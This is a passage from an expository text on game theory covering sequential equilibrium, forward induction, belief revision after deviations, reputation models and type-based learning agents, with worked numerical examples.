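- *Consistency.* Some sequence of completely mixed strategies converges to s, and the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from that sequence converge to μ. In symbols, μ(x) = lim P(x | h) for every history x in information set h, where P comes from the strategies in the sequence.

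Perfect equilibrium requires each choice to be optimal while the other players still tremble slightly, whereas sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit, as the trembles go to zero. In sequential equilibrium, trembles therefore determine only what a player who sees a deviation believes about past moves, and she predicts future moves directly from the equilibrium strategy profile s.

Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, points out that an assessment has a built-in independence assumption. A player's view of later behaviour stays the same whatever she has observed about past moves.

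In the concert game, C can be a past or a future event. If Ann picks her concert just before Bob picks his, and he does not see her choice, it is a past event, and consistency makes him certain that she chose M because her slips are independent. If Bob picks first, her choice is a future event, and he predicts M from her strategy. He chooses m in both cases.

Consistency restricts beliefs much less when they concern past moves by someone with private information. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) gives an example from a market for lemons, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A seller receives good or bad news about quality and then quotes a price. The paper treats a price that no seller was supposed to quote as a slip. It lets the probabilities of a slip after good news and after bad news both go to zero, but makes the first negligible compared with the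 second. In the limit, a buyer who sees such a price is certain that the news was bad.

Suppose, for instance, that good and bad news are equally likely, and that a seller quotes the odd price with probability ε² after good news and ε after bad. A buyer who sees that price assigns bad news a probability of 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. If the two rates are swapped, the buyer becomes certain of good news in the limit. A theorist can therefore justify almost any belief about the past by choosing which probability shrinks faster, but no such choice will make the buyer expect later departures from the equilibrium.

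Economists who apply game theory rarely work with trembles. Watson notes that constructing the required sequences can be cumbersome, although *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) offers a numerical method. Neither Selten's concept nor Kreps and Wilson's is defined for games with infinitely many actions. Most applied work uses *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which puts conditions on beliefs without mentioning trembles. It is also usually stated as an assessment, so it too assumes that a player who has deviated will follow its expected plan from then on, but it lacks the intended justification that deviations are accidental slips.

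### When a belief about the past implies more deviations

Kreps and Wilson gave consistency a more intuitive reading. A player who is surprised rethinks the game, forms an alternative hypothesis about the strategies the others have been using, and derives her beliefs from that hypothesis. Beliefs that fit this description are *structurally consistent*. Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent.

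Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed by example that beliefs can be consistent in the trembling-hand sense even when no single alternative hypothesis about the players' strategies would produce them. More seriously, they found that even when such a hypothesis exists, it may conflict with the assumption that there will be no further defections.

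*Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, a 2023 draft by Milchtaich, presents their three-player example with payoffs. A coin toss decides whether the players move in the order 1–2–3 or 3–2–1, and none of them learns the result.

- Whoever moves first can quit or proceed. Quitting ends the game and gives players 1 and 3 a payoff of 1 each and player 2 nothing.
- If the first mover proceeds, player 2 can guess who it was. A correct guess gives player 2 a payoff of 3 and the others nothing. A wrong guess gives player 2 nothing and the others 3 each.
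- Player 2 can also pass, which leads to a last move by the remaining player. Player 2 then gets 2 and the others get nothing, whatever that last move is.

In every Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 3 both quit. Proceeding would give player 1 a payoff of 3 whenever player 2 wrongly guessed player 3, so player 1 quits only if the probability of that guess is at most 1/3. Likewise, player 3 quits only if the probability that player 2 guesses player 1 is at most 1/3. Player 2 must therefore plan to pass with probability at least 1/3.

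Passing gives player 2 a payoff of 2, and guessing gives an expected payoff of three times the probability that the guess is right. Player 2 is therefore willing to pass only if neither suspect is more than two thirds likely to have been the one who proceeded, which means each must be at least one third likely.

Suppose that player 2, surprised to be moving at all, looks for a single pair of strategies for players 1 and 3 that would explain it. For player 2 to suspect both of them, each must proceed with positive probability. Neither player 1 nor player 3 knows whether they are moving first or last, so a strategy that sometimes proceeds at the first move also sometimes proceeds at the last. Player 2's explanation therefore implies that the next player may also deviate, but sequential rationality requires player 2 to assume that the next player will quit.

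Trembles avoid the contradiction. If players 1 and 3 each proceed by mistake with probability ε, player 2 considers each equally likely to have deviated, and the chance that the other also proceeds is only ε. As ε goes to zero, player 2 comes to believe that exactly one of them deviated, without knowing which. No single pair of independent strategies can represent this belief, but a mixture of the hypotheses "only player 1 deviated" and "only player 3 deviated" can.

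Kreps and Ramey show that the difficulties disappear if players may hold such mixtures. But a player who holds one treats the others' strategies as correlated, since one of them deviated if and only if the other did not. Kreps and Ramey write that such correlation arises naturally if no action can really have zero probability. Once theorists allow it, however, other kinds of correlation may seem just as reasonable, including some that sequential equilibrium forbids. Ann's plan "In, then C" also breaks independence, because it links two deviations by one player. For games in which players receive private recommendations from a common source, *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) derives everyone's beliefs after a surprise from one slightly perturbed joint distribution of recommendations.

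The contradiction does no harm in the example, because the last move affects nobody's payoff and player 2 loses nothing by predicting it badly. Van Damme thinks the fault lies in the idea of rethinking the game, since rational players would have foreseen the surprise and done their rethinking at the start. He also objects that a player who really came to believe in new strategies ought to choose the best reply to those, not to the old ones. This second objection is hard to set aside, because the theory has the player use one hypothesis to explain past moves and another to predict future ones.

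### Assuming no more deviations than necessary

Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, proposes a way to keep the two together without trembles. When a player finds herself at an information set U that the equilibrium strategies would never reach, she looks for the smallest changes to those strategies that would explain it. A set of actions is *minimally sufficient* for U if two things hold:

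1. When the players take every action in the set and otherwise follow their strategies, play reaches U with positive probability.
2. No smaller selection from the set would do.

Each minimally sufficient set gives one belief at U by Bayes' rule. The Kreps and Ramey game has two such sets for player 2, one containing only player 1's decision to proceed and the other containing only player 3's. The hypothesis that both players are inclined to proceed assumes more than is needed.

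Milchtaich proves that these beliefs never "taint" the rest of the game. Every path to U must include all the actions in the minimal set, because otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. Players remember their own moves, so the path cannot return to an information set where one of those deviations occurred. The altered strategies therefore agree with the original ones from U onward. The player can base both her view of the past and her forecast on a single hypothesis, and she expects no further deviations.

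Several minimal explanations may be available, and Milchtaich sees no reason to let the theorist pick one. In an *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, every choice must be optimal under all of them. Equivalently, the strategies must form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent belief, not just with some. The two definitions are equivalent because every consistent belief is a mixture of the minimal ones, and a choice that is best under each of several beliefs is also best under any mixture of them.

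The requirement is so strong that some games have no such equilibrium. The Kreps and Ramey game has none because passing is not optimal when player 2 is certain who proceeded.

Even a very simple game can have no complete pair of strategies that qualifies. Suppose player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 3 or enter by one of two doors for at most 2. Player 2 sees that player 1 has entered but not by which door, and wants to match the door. Player 1 stays out, but player 2 has no reply to entry that is best whichever door player 1 used.

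Milchtaich's remedy is to leave some choices open by making a solution a set of strategy combinations. The set may exclude a strategy only if a remaining strategy does at least as well under every minimal explanation. In the game with two doors, such a set contains all of player 2's strategies but only one of player 1's, staying out. Such a solution always exists because the set of all strategies qualifies, though that set doesn't narrow down how anyone will play.

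The solution can still be informative. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a dollar is equally likely to be in a blue or a yellow box. Player 1 knows which and names a price for the information. Player 2 pays or refuses, then opens one box. In perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 can earn any amount from 0 to 50 cents. For example, a price of 10 cents can be an equilibrium because player 2 may take any other price as a sign that the dollar is in the blue box, refuse to pay, and open that box.

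Agnosticism allows only a price of 50 cents. An unexpected price of 30 cents could just as well come from a player 1 who deviates only when the dollar is in the yellow box. Every way of refusing does worse than paying under at least one of the two explanations, so player 2 cannot rule out paying, and player 1 has a reason to ask for more than 10 cents.

The agnostic approach changes nothing for Ann and Bob. If Bob expects Out and then M, the only minimally sufficient set contains only In. He does not need to suppose that Ann will also depart from M, so he expects M and chooses m, and the Out equilibrium is therefore agnostic.

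This answer depends on counting each deviating move separately. "In, then M" departs from Ann's expected strategy once and "In, then C" departs from it twice, but she might have planned either one from the beginning. Milchtaich discusses a similar game and accepts that the simplest explanation is not always the most convincing, because a first deviation may be a sign that the player intends a second.

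## When should a deviation be read as deliberate?

The forecast with the fewest deviating moves is "In, then M", but that plan gives Ann at most 1, less than the 2 she gets from staying Out. A Bob who still thinks she is rational therefore expects C and chooses c. If Ann foresees this, she goes In and gets 3, so the Out equilibrium does not survive this reasoning.

Game theorists call this *forward induction*, which means reading an unexpected move, where possible, as part of a rational plan and predicting the rest of the game from that plan. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, traces the idea to a 1981 conference presentation by Elon Kohlberg. Five years later, Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens wrote a short speech for a player in Ann's position. In it, she points out that she gave up a sure 2 to play on, and asks the other player to think about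 that before choosing. Ann doesn't need to give the speech, because Bob can work out the argument himself.

Explaining a deviation as a tremble, or accidental mistake, leaves out the deviator's interests. Milchtaich notes that the beliefs behind sequential equilibrium depend on the shape of the game tree and not on the payoffs, and suggests that beliefs about past deviations should fit the deviator's interests. Under forward induction, forecasts of the deviator's next moves should fit those interests too.

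### Rationality as a working hypothesis

A player *strongly believes* a claim if she is certain of it at every history that does not contradict it. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2001) compares such a claim to a working hypothesis, which a player adopts at the start and gives up only when the evidence refutes it. Unlike full belief, strong belief can apply to claims that a move might refute, such as the claim that a co-player is rational.

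Bob's prediction depends on which claim he strongly believes. Suppose he starts out certain that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose m. Together these beliefs imply that she stays Out, although either one alone is compatible with In. If she goes In, he has to give up at least one of them. If he strongly believes that she is rational, he gives up his view of her expectations and predicts C. But if he strongly believes only the conjunction of the two claims, In refutes it, and he may keep either claim. He could then decide that she expected m and went In irrationally, much as he does when he treats In as a slip.

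*Common strong belief in rationality* applies the idea in layers. Let R₁ be the event that everyone is rational, and write SB(E) for the event that each player strongly believes what E says about the others. Then

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∩ SB(Rₙ).

In R₂, players are rational and strongly believe that the others are rational. In R₃, they also strongly believe that the others satisfy R₂, and so on. If a move shows that Ann does not satisfy R₂, Bob falls back on R₁, the assumption that she is rational, and keeps it for as long as her moves allow. He therefore always credits her with the greatest strategic sophistication consistent with her moves. Battigalli named this the *best-rationalization principle*.

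### Strong rationalizability

A procedure called *strong rationalizability* finds the strategies that fit these assumptions. Like backwards rationalizability, it works round by round. For each earlier round, a player's belief at a history must give probability one to the co-players' strategies that survived that round, provided some of them could have led to that history. The same surviving strategy must then match both a co-player's past moves and its future ones, whereas backwards rationalizability requires a match only with the *future* moves.

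| Round | Concert game: Ann | Concert game: Bob | Four-move game: Ann | Four-move game: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out–C, Out–M, In–C | c, m | leave–leave, leave–stay, stay–stay | leave–leave, stay–leave |
| 2 | Out–C, Out–M, In–C | c | leave–leave | stay–leave |
| 3 | In–C | c | leave–leave | stay–leave |

In the concert game, round 1 deletes In–M, so in round 2 Bob can explain In only by In–C, and he chooses c. In round 3 Ann expects c and goes In. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that the surviving strategies are exactly those that players can use under rationality and common strong belief in rationality, if the model includes every possible type.

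In the four-move game, round 1 again deletes stay–leave, so if Ann stays at move 1, Bob can explain it only as part of stay–stay. He expects her to stay again, so he stays at move 2 and plans to leave at move 4. If he treated her move as a slip, he would leave at move 2. Ann leaves at move 1 in either case, because she knows that Bob would leave at move 4 and that staying could get her no more than 1.

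Battigalli and De Vito report a more general result, that every path consistent with forward-induction reasoning is also consistent with backward-induction reasoning. In a perfect-information game without relevant ties, only one path is consistent with backward induction, so forward induction must lead to it too. This helps explain why the two agree on the path here.

When players move at the same time, backward-induction reasoning may leave several paths. In the concert game it allows three: Ann stays Out, or she goes In and chooses C while Bob chooses either c or m. Forward induction keeps only the path on which both go to Chopin. Bob's interpretation matters to Ann here because, once he expects C, his best reply is c, the choice she hoped for. In the four-move game, by contrast, the plan he ascribes to her works only if he makes a bad choice at the end, which he does not intend to do.

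### The objection to backward induction

Robert Rosenthal's *centipede game* became the standard example in debates about backward induction. Ann and Bob again take turns choosing whether to leave or stay, with payoffs from Battigalli and Siniscalchi.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob leaves at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ann leaves at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
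| Bob leaves at move 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bob stays at move 4 | 5 | 3 |

At each move, the player whose turn it is does better by leaving than by staying if the other player will leave next. By backward induction, Ann therefore leaves immediately, although both players would do better if they stayed for a while.

Rosenthal, Ken Binmore, Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny were among those who questioned the reasoning. The argument assumes that the players share a belief in one another's rationality, and it concludes that Ann leaves. That conclusion depends on what Bob would do if she stayed. But if the argument is sound, her staying would show that the assumption was false, so Bob could no longer use it to predict her next move.

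*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) lists several things Bob might doubt: Ann's rationality, her belief that he is rational, and her belief that he believes she is rational. Any of these doubts could break the chain of reasoning, and they need not be large. At move 2 Bob gets 2 by leaving. If he stays, he gets 1 if Ann leaves next and 4 if she stays and he leaves after her, so he should stay if he thinks the chance of her staying is above one third. Ann should stay at move 1 if she thinks doing so has more than a one-in-three chance of persuading Bob to stay.

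Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that a perfect-information game ends as backward induction predicts if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof requires players to be rational even at points they know play will never reach. Aumann (1998) showed in *On the Centipede Game* that a weaker condition is enough for the centipede game. It only has to be common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally wherever they actually have to move.

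The proof starts from the latest move that play could reach under this assumption. If that were move 3, Bob would know at move 2 that Ann was about to leave. Her leaving would give him 1, but he could get 2 by leaving first, so a rational Bob would leave and play could not reach move 3. The same argument rules out every move except the first.

Aumann considers the objection unsound, and this proof does not require asking how players would behave at points they never reach. However, it does not help Bob once he has seen Ann stay. He can infer that rationality was not common knowledge at the start, but not which part of that common knowledge was missing. The proof is also specific to the centipede game, because in other games rationality only at the points reached does not generally lead to backward induction.

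If Bob interprets Ann's deviation as a mistake, he can still predict what she will do next, because a slip does not refute his belief that she plans well. But he has to trust that she will carry out the rest of her plan, and one can restate the objection as a doubt about whether she will.

### Deliberate, but with different preferences

Bob can also reach the backward-induction forecast without treating Ann's move as a slip. In Perea's *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (2004), players always believe that their co-players are acting optimally. When a move surprises them, they change their beliefs about what the co-player wants as little as possible.

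Perea's example is a game of three moves. Ann can leave at once (ending 1). If she stays, Bob can leave (ending 2). If he stays too, Ann can leave (ending 3) or stay (ending 4). Bob ranks the endings 4, 2, 3, 1, from best to worst. He initially believes that Ann ranks them 3, 1, 4, 2 and that she expects him to leave. If so, she should leave at once, but she stays.

Bob could suppose that she had expected him to stay, which would have let her reach ending 3. But to explain why she expected that, he would also have to change his view of what she believes about his preferences or his beliefs. Changing only his view of her preferences is enough to explain her move, so Perea counts it as the smaller revision.

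Ann must then prefer ending 2 to ending 1. Perea measures the size of such a revision by counting the pairs of endings whose order changes.

| Ann's revised ranking, best first | Pairs that change order | Her forecast last move | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | leave | leave |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | stay | stay |

The smallest possible revision has size two, and every revision of that size still ranks ending 3 above ending 4. Bob therefore still expects Ann to leave at her last move, so he leaves now, which is the backward induction choice. Perea proves the same result for all perfect-information games in which players have strict preferences over the endings, if they share a belief in these principles and in the initial preferences.

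The result depends on how one measures the size of a revision. Perea assumes that Bob is equally sure of each comparison Ann makes and that her comparisons are independent, but acknowledges that real cases may violate this. Suppose ending 1 resembles ending 3, and ending 2 resembles ending 4. If Ann turns out to prefer 2 to 1, Bob has some reason to think that she also prefers 4 to 3. The ranking 4, 3, 2, 1 may then be the smaller revision, and Bob should stay. If players need only update by Bayes' rule, rather than change their beliefs as little as possible, the assumptions no longer single out backward induction.

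### What Bob has to know

Forward induction also depends on what the observer knows about the deviator's payoffs. In the concert game, Bob must know that Ann prefers staying at home to hearing Mozart with him. If he is wrong about this, going In for Mozart may be a sensible plan for her. He does not need to know how strong her preference is. Guarino develops a version of forward induction in which players know only how the others rank the outcomes, and shows that it still gives the backward-induction outcome in perfect-information games without relevant ties.

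He also needs some idea of what Ann could reasonably believe about him. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, imagine a society with a "lady's choice convention", where everyone takes for granted that a lady who gets to move will go for her favourite outcome. In the concert game, the same convention about Bob would make Ann certain that he will choose m, so she would not go In if she were rational. If she did go In, Bob would have no rational plan to ascribe to her and could expect her to choose either concert. Common strong belief in rationality can hold in this society while Ann stays Out.

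If players could instead hold any belief, In–C could again be a rational plan, and Bob would have to use it to explain In. Allowing more beliefs therefore removes the Out outcome. An observer who does not know the local conventions may attribute a move to a purpose that no rational player there would have had.

Even when a rational plan exists, it may be a strange one. In the four-move game, staying at move 1 makes sense only if Ann thinks Bob is likely to stay at move 4, where leaving is better for him. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call such a belief "unsophisticated". They say their theorem should help potential users of strong rationalizability judge whether the assumptions are plausible in a given situation, and they do not offer it as unqualified support for the concept.

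Suppose one Ann in a thousand is this naive, and the others mean to leave but slip 1 per cent of the time, independently at each move. After Ann stays once, she has only about a 10 per cent chance of staying again. With evenly spaced payoffs, Bob should leave. But if he strongly believes that she is rational, he rules out slips from the start and becomes certain that she is naive.

A sensible plan can sometimes explain the same kind of move. In the centipede game, Ann might stay at move 1 hoping that Bob will stay at move 2, so that she can leave at move 3 with a payoff of 3. Her hope is consistent with Bob being rational, since he could reasonably stay if he expected her to stay again. The best-rationalization principle selects this explanation over the one in which she hopes he will stay at move 4. Bob therefore expects her to leave at move 3, so he leaves at move 2, as he would if he thought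 her move was a slip.

### When no rational plan fits

If staying Out gave Ann 4, no rational plan would include In, whatever she believed about Bob. Strong belief in her rationality would then not restrict what Bob expects after In. Battigalli and De Vito point out that it does not determine which part of rationality he should give up. He may decide that Ann followed her plan but planned badly, or that she planned well but failed to follow her plan. They also analyse players who always prefer to believe that the others follow their plans, and find that this preference leads to the same set of strategies.

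Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, build on *level-k thinking*, which experimental economists use to describe people who reason a limited number of steps ahead. It starts with a simple belief about the other players, often that all their strategies are equally likely. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to that belief, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In *strong* level-k thinking, a player who sees a surprising move assumes her co-player reasons at the highest level below her own that could have produced it. If no lower level could have produced it, she returns to the simple belief.

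Applied to the concert game, with equal chances as the simple belief, the model gives the following choices for two values of Out.

| Level | Ann, if Out gives her 2 | Bob, if Out gives her 2 | Ann, if Out gives her 1.4 | Bob, if Out gives her 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out | m | In, then C | m |
| 2 | Out | m | Out | c |
| 3 and above | Out | m | In, then C | c |

A level-1 Ann values "In, then C" at 1.5, half of 3. If Out gives her 2, she stays Out, and so does Ann at every higher level. A level-2 Bob who sees In cannot explain it as the choice of a level-1 Ann, so he expects her to choose a concert at random, and he goes to Mozart for an expected 1.5. If Out gives her only 1.4, a level-1 Ann goes In, and Bob can explain the move. In that case, both play as forward induction predicts from level 3 upward.

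Forward induction gives the same answer for any value of Out between 1 and 3, but this model's answer changes at 1.5. Schipper and Zhou find a similar switch in their version of the game. They see it as both a way to test the model and a difficulty for experimenters, who control the money at stake but not how much people value it.

The starting belief matters most when the model has no better explanation for a deviation. After an inexplicable move, Bob expects Ann to choose at random in the model, but to return to her plan in Selten's theory. In the concert game, he chooses Mozart under either expectation. In Schipper and Zhou's version of the four-move game, however, he stays at move 2 if he expects Ann to choose at random and leaves if he expects her to follow the rest of her plan.

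## When does a deviation reveal a different kind of player?

After a surprise, a level-k Bob changes his mind about how well Ann reasons, which is one aspect of her type. If he had thought from the start that Ann could be one of several types, some of which might make the surprising move, he could use Bayes' rule to work out which type she probably is.

### One deviation and two types

Suppose a co-player takes a series of steps, and at each one she either follows her expected plan or deviates. A reliable co-player deviates on 1 per cent of steps and an unreliable one on 30 per cent. Each type's deviations are independent from step to step, and 5 per cent of co-players are unreliable. (These rates are for illustration and do not come from measurements.)

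Before the observer has seen anything, the chance of a deviation at the next step is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245. If the co-player then deviates,

P(unreliable | deviation) = (0.05 × 0.30) / 0.0245 ≈ 0.61.

The chance that she also deviates at the next step is now 0.61 × 0.30 + 0.39 × 0.01, or about 19 per cent.

Odds make longer histories easier to follow. A deviation multiplies the odds of "unreliable" by 0.30/0.01 = 30, and a conforming step multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. Ten conforming steps therefore roughly cancel one deviation.

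| What the observer has seen | Probability of "unreliable" | Chance of deviating next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 2.5% |
| One deviation | 61% | 19% |
| One deviation, then five conforming steps | 22% | 7% |
| One deviation, then ten conforming steps | 5% | 2.4% |
| Two deviations | 98% | 29% |

The order of the steps makes no difference, so a deviation after ten conforming steps also leaves the probability at about 5 per cent.

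Bob's beliefs about Ann can change a lot without changing what he does. A forecast of 19 per cent is too low to change his choice in either game, because he chooses c in the concert game only if he thinks C is more than 75 per cent likely, and he stays in the four-move game with evenly spaced payoffs only if he thinks a second deviation is more than 50 per cent likely.

### Continued trust as a special case

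Let e be the co-player's deviation rate, which the observer does not know. Then

P(deviates next | has just deviated) = E[e²] / E[e] = E[e] + Var(e) / E[e].

A deviation therefore leaves the observer's forecast unchanged only if the variance of the error rate e is zero, meaning that the observer has no doubt about its value. This happens if all types deviate equally often, or if the observer gives unreliable types a prior probability of zero.

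Independent slips are not enough to justify ignoring a past deviation when predicting later play. Each type in the example slips independently, as Selten assumed, but an observer who does not know the type should still consider further deviations more likely after seeing one.

The prior matters much more after a deviation than before it.

| Prior probability of "unreliable" | Chance of deviating, before any deviation | Chance of deviating again, after one |
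|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 27% |

No observation can raise a probability of zero. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) illustrates this with a naval battle in 1597, when 13 Korean ships faced more than 120 Japanese ones in a narrow strait. The Japanese did not know that the current would reverse, and they did not consider the possibility even when a highly skilled Korean admiral who knew the waters chose to fight there against such odds. When the current turned, the Japanese ships drifted into one another, and 30 were lost.

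### Types that change and types that pretend

If a co-player's type never changes, a deviation after a long clean record gives almost no reason to think she is unreliable. After thirty conforming steps and then a deviation, the probability that she is unreliable is only about 1 in 20,000. But if there is a 10 per cent chance before each step that her type is redrawn from the same population, the probability that she is unreliable at the next step is 1.4 per cent even after a very long clean record, and a deviation raises it to about 30 per cent.

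Following the plan is evidence of reliability only because unreliable co-players follow it less often. If an unreliable co-player can imitate a reliable one until something valuable is at stake, her good behaviour before then is not evidence that she is reliable. Economists have studied such imitation in models of reputation.

### How a small doubt creates a reputation

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) start from a game by Selten in which a chain store faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor sees what happened to the earlier ones, then decides whether to enter the market. If a competitor enters, the store can fight or give in.

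| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a, which is more than 1 |
| It enters and the store gives in | b, between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| It enters and the store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

The store has no reason to fight the last entrant, so it has no reputation to protect when it faces the one before, and so on back to the first. By this backward induction, everyone enters and the store always gives in. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this implies strange beliefs, because an entrant who has watched the store fight every earlier entrant still expects it to give in next time.

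Kreps and Wilson add a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving in. Let p be the current probability of "strong" and n the number of entrants left, including the one now deciding. In their equilibrium:

- A strong store always fights. If the store ever gives in, entrants conclude that it is weak, and all later ones enter.
- If p is at least bⁿ⁻¹ and more than one entrant is left, a weak store also fights every time. A fight then reveals nothing, and p stays the same.
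- If p is lower but still positive, a weak store fights only some of the time, at a rate that makes p rise to exactly bⁿ⁻¹ after a fight. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/bⁿ⁻¹.

If the chance of a fight is f, entering is worth b − f. A competitor therefore enters only if f is below b, which means p is below bⁿ.

For example, suppose b is 1/2 and p starts at 1/10. While four or more competitors are left, p is above bⁿ, so the next one stays out. With three left, the chance of a fight is 0.1/0.25, or 40 per cent, so the next competitor enters. If the store fights, p rises to 1/4. Even if p starts at only 1/1000, competitors stay out while more than ten are left.

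This model still needs an assumption about what players believe after some surprises. Once the store gives in, entrants reduce p to zero, so if it later fights, Bayes' rule does not determine what they should believe. Kreps and Wilson assume that entrants still believe the store is weak, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and say that some other beliefs would work as well.

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, entrants allow for a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and a small chance that it follows one of always giving in. As these chances approach zero, so does the probability of an actual fight, but the probability that the threat of a fight deters entry does not.

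### Cooperation with someone who might be unusual

The same reasoning can support cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a* > 1 and the cooperator gets *b* < 0. If both know how many rounds there are and have no doubts about each other, backward induction leads them to defect in every round.

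Now suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability δ that Ann can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's previous move. If an ordinary Ann defects just after Bob has cooperated, she proves that she is ordinary. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so she gains at most a. If she cooperates with n rounds left, she gets at least b now and at least δ(n − 2) + 3b − a later. Cooperating is therefore better whenever

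n > (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ.

With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 72. In a game of 1,000 rounds, an ordinary Ann therefore imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 928, and Bob learns nothing about her type from those rounds. The number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so the players may defect much less often.

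Bob may even know that Ann is ordinary, as long as she is not sure that he knows. She then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if deceived because he benefits too.

However, not every small doubt has this effect. If Bob's only doubt is whether Ann enjoys mutual cooperation, and both players know that Bob does not enjoy it, they both defect in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1993) reports an experiment in which people's choices strongly supported the theory's prediction.

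### Which equilibria survive doubts about payoffs?

The reputation models hold the size of the doubt fixed and lengthen the game, whereas Levine and colleagues hold the game fixed and let the doubt shrink towards zero. They call an equilibrium *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, not counting strategies that differ from it only at histories the player's own moves prevent. They ask which equilibria of the original game are limits of strict equilibria in games with slight doubts about payoffs.

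If a player may know more about a co-player's payoffs than the co-player does, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises passes the test. In the proof, each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning determined to follow a particular strategy. The payoffs are set so that a sane player with a crazy co-player does best by following the original equilibrium. An unexpected move is then a sign that somebody is crazy, so the sane players have good reason to stick to their strategies.

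Some equilibria that are not subgame perfect pass even if players are uncertain only about each other's payoffs and their types are independent. In the four-move game, suppose Ann plans to leave at both of her turns, while Bob plans to stay at move 2 and leave at move 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, since Ann could get at most 1 by staying at move 1. It is not subgame perfect, because Bob should leave at move 2 if he expects Ann to leave at move 3.

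Now suppose there is a tiny chance that Ann is a type who is best off staying at both turns, whatever Bob does. Ordinary Anns leave at once, so if she stays, Bob knows she is the unusual type. He expects her to stay again, and staying is now his only best reply. This holds however rare the unusual type is, provided that ordinary Anns do not stay by mistake even more often.

Levine and colleagues also consider players whose types are related, perhaps because they "had similar teachers when they learned game theory". One player's deviation can then change what an observer expects from another player.

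An equilibrium passes this test if it survives some kind of slight doubt. In *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs*, Takahashi and Tercieux (2020) ask which outcomes survive every kind. One of their examples is the concert game with a small chance that Ann is a Chopin lover, for whom "In, then C" is best whatever Bob does. As before, an ordinary Ann cannot always stay Out, because Bob would then answer In with c. She also cannot go In only some of the time. She would go In only if she then chose C, since M gives her at most 1. Bob would therefore expect C from everyone who went In and choose c, so she would always prefer In. The Out outcome therefore does not survive every kind of slight doubt.

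They prove that in almost every perfect-information game, the backward-induction outcome is the only one that survives every slight doubt. Such doubt may still greatly change how a player responds to a deviation. In another of their examples, Ann can end the game or pass the move to Bob, who has one best reply. They then add a small chance that Ann is a type who always passes, against whom a different reply is better. This game has an equilibrium in which Ann still almost always ends the game, but Bob chooses between the two replies by tossing a coin if she passes.

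Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that forward induction's predictions can also change if players disagree even slightly about which payoffs are possible. A player may then choose a move that is rational for her but that her co-player cannot explain, and exploit his confusion. Backward-induction predictions hold despite these disagreements, because backward induction does not require players to find a purpose behind each unexpected move.

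### Agents that keep a list of types

Computer scientists use beliefs about types to build agents that can work with unfamiliar partners. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a general version of this method. The agent starts with a list of types. Each type is a complete program that takes the history H so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The agent then updates its beliefs by

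P(type | H) ∝ P(type) × the product of the probabilities that the type gave to each observed action.

The agent considers possible futures, weights them by its beliefs about the co-player's type, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Because every type is a complete program, the agent has a prediction of what the co-player will do even in situations it has never encountered.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts eventually become accurate if the partner's true type is fixed and every type on the list, including the true one, has a positive prior probability. But the agent may still never learn which type the partner is. For example, two types might respond to a defection by switching to permanent defection, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the partner has switched, it will always defect whichever type it is, so its later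 actions can't show which of the two it is.

Multiplying probabilities can fail if the co-player's type changes. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and the co-player switches between them at random. Once she has played both actions, the product for each type is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Adding the probabilities avoids this but works badly when types behave alike. In the example with reliable and unreliable co-players, an observer who added probabilities would eventually put the probability of "unreliable" at about 3.6 per cent if the co-player was reliable and 4.2 per cent if she was not.

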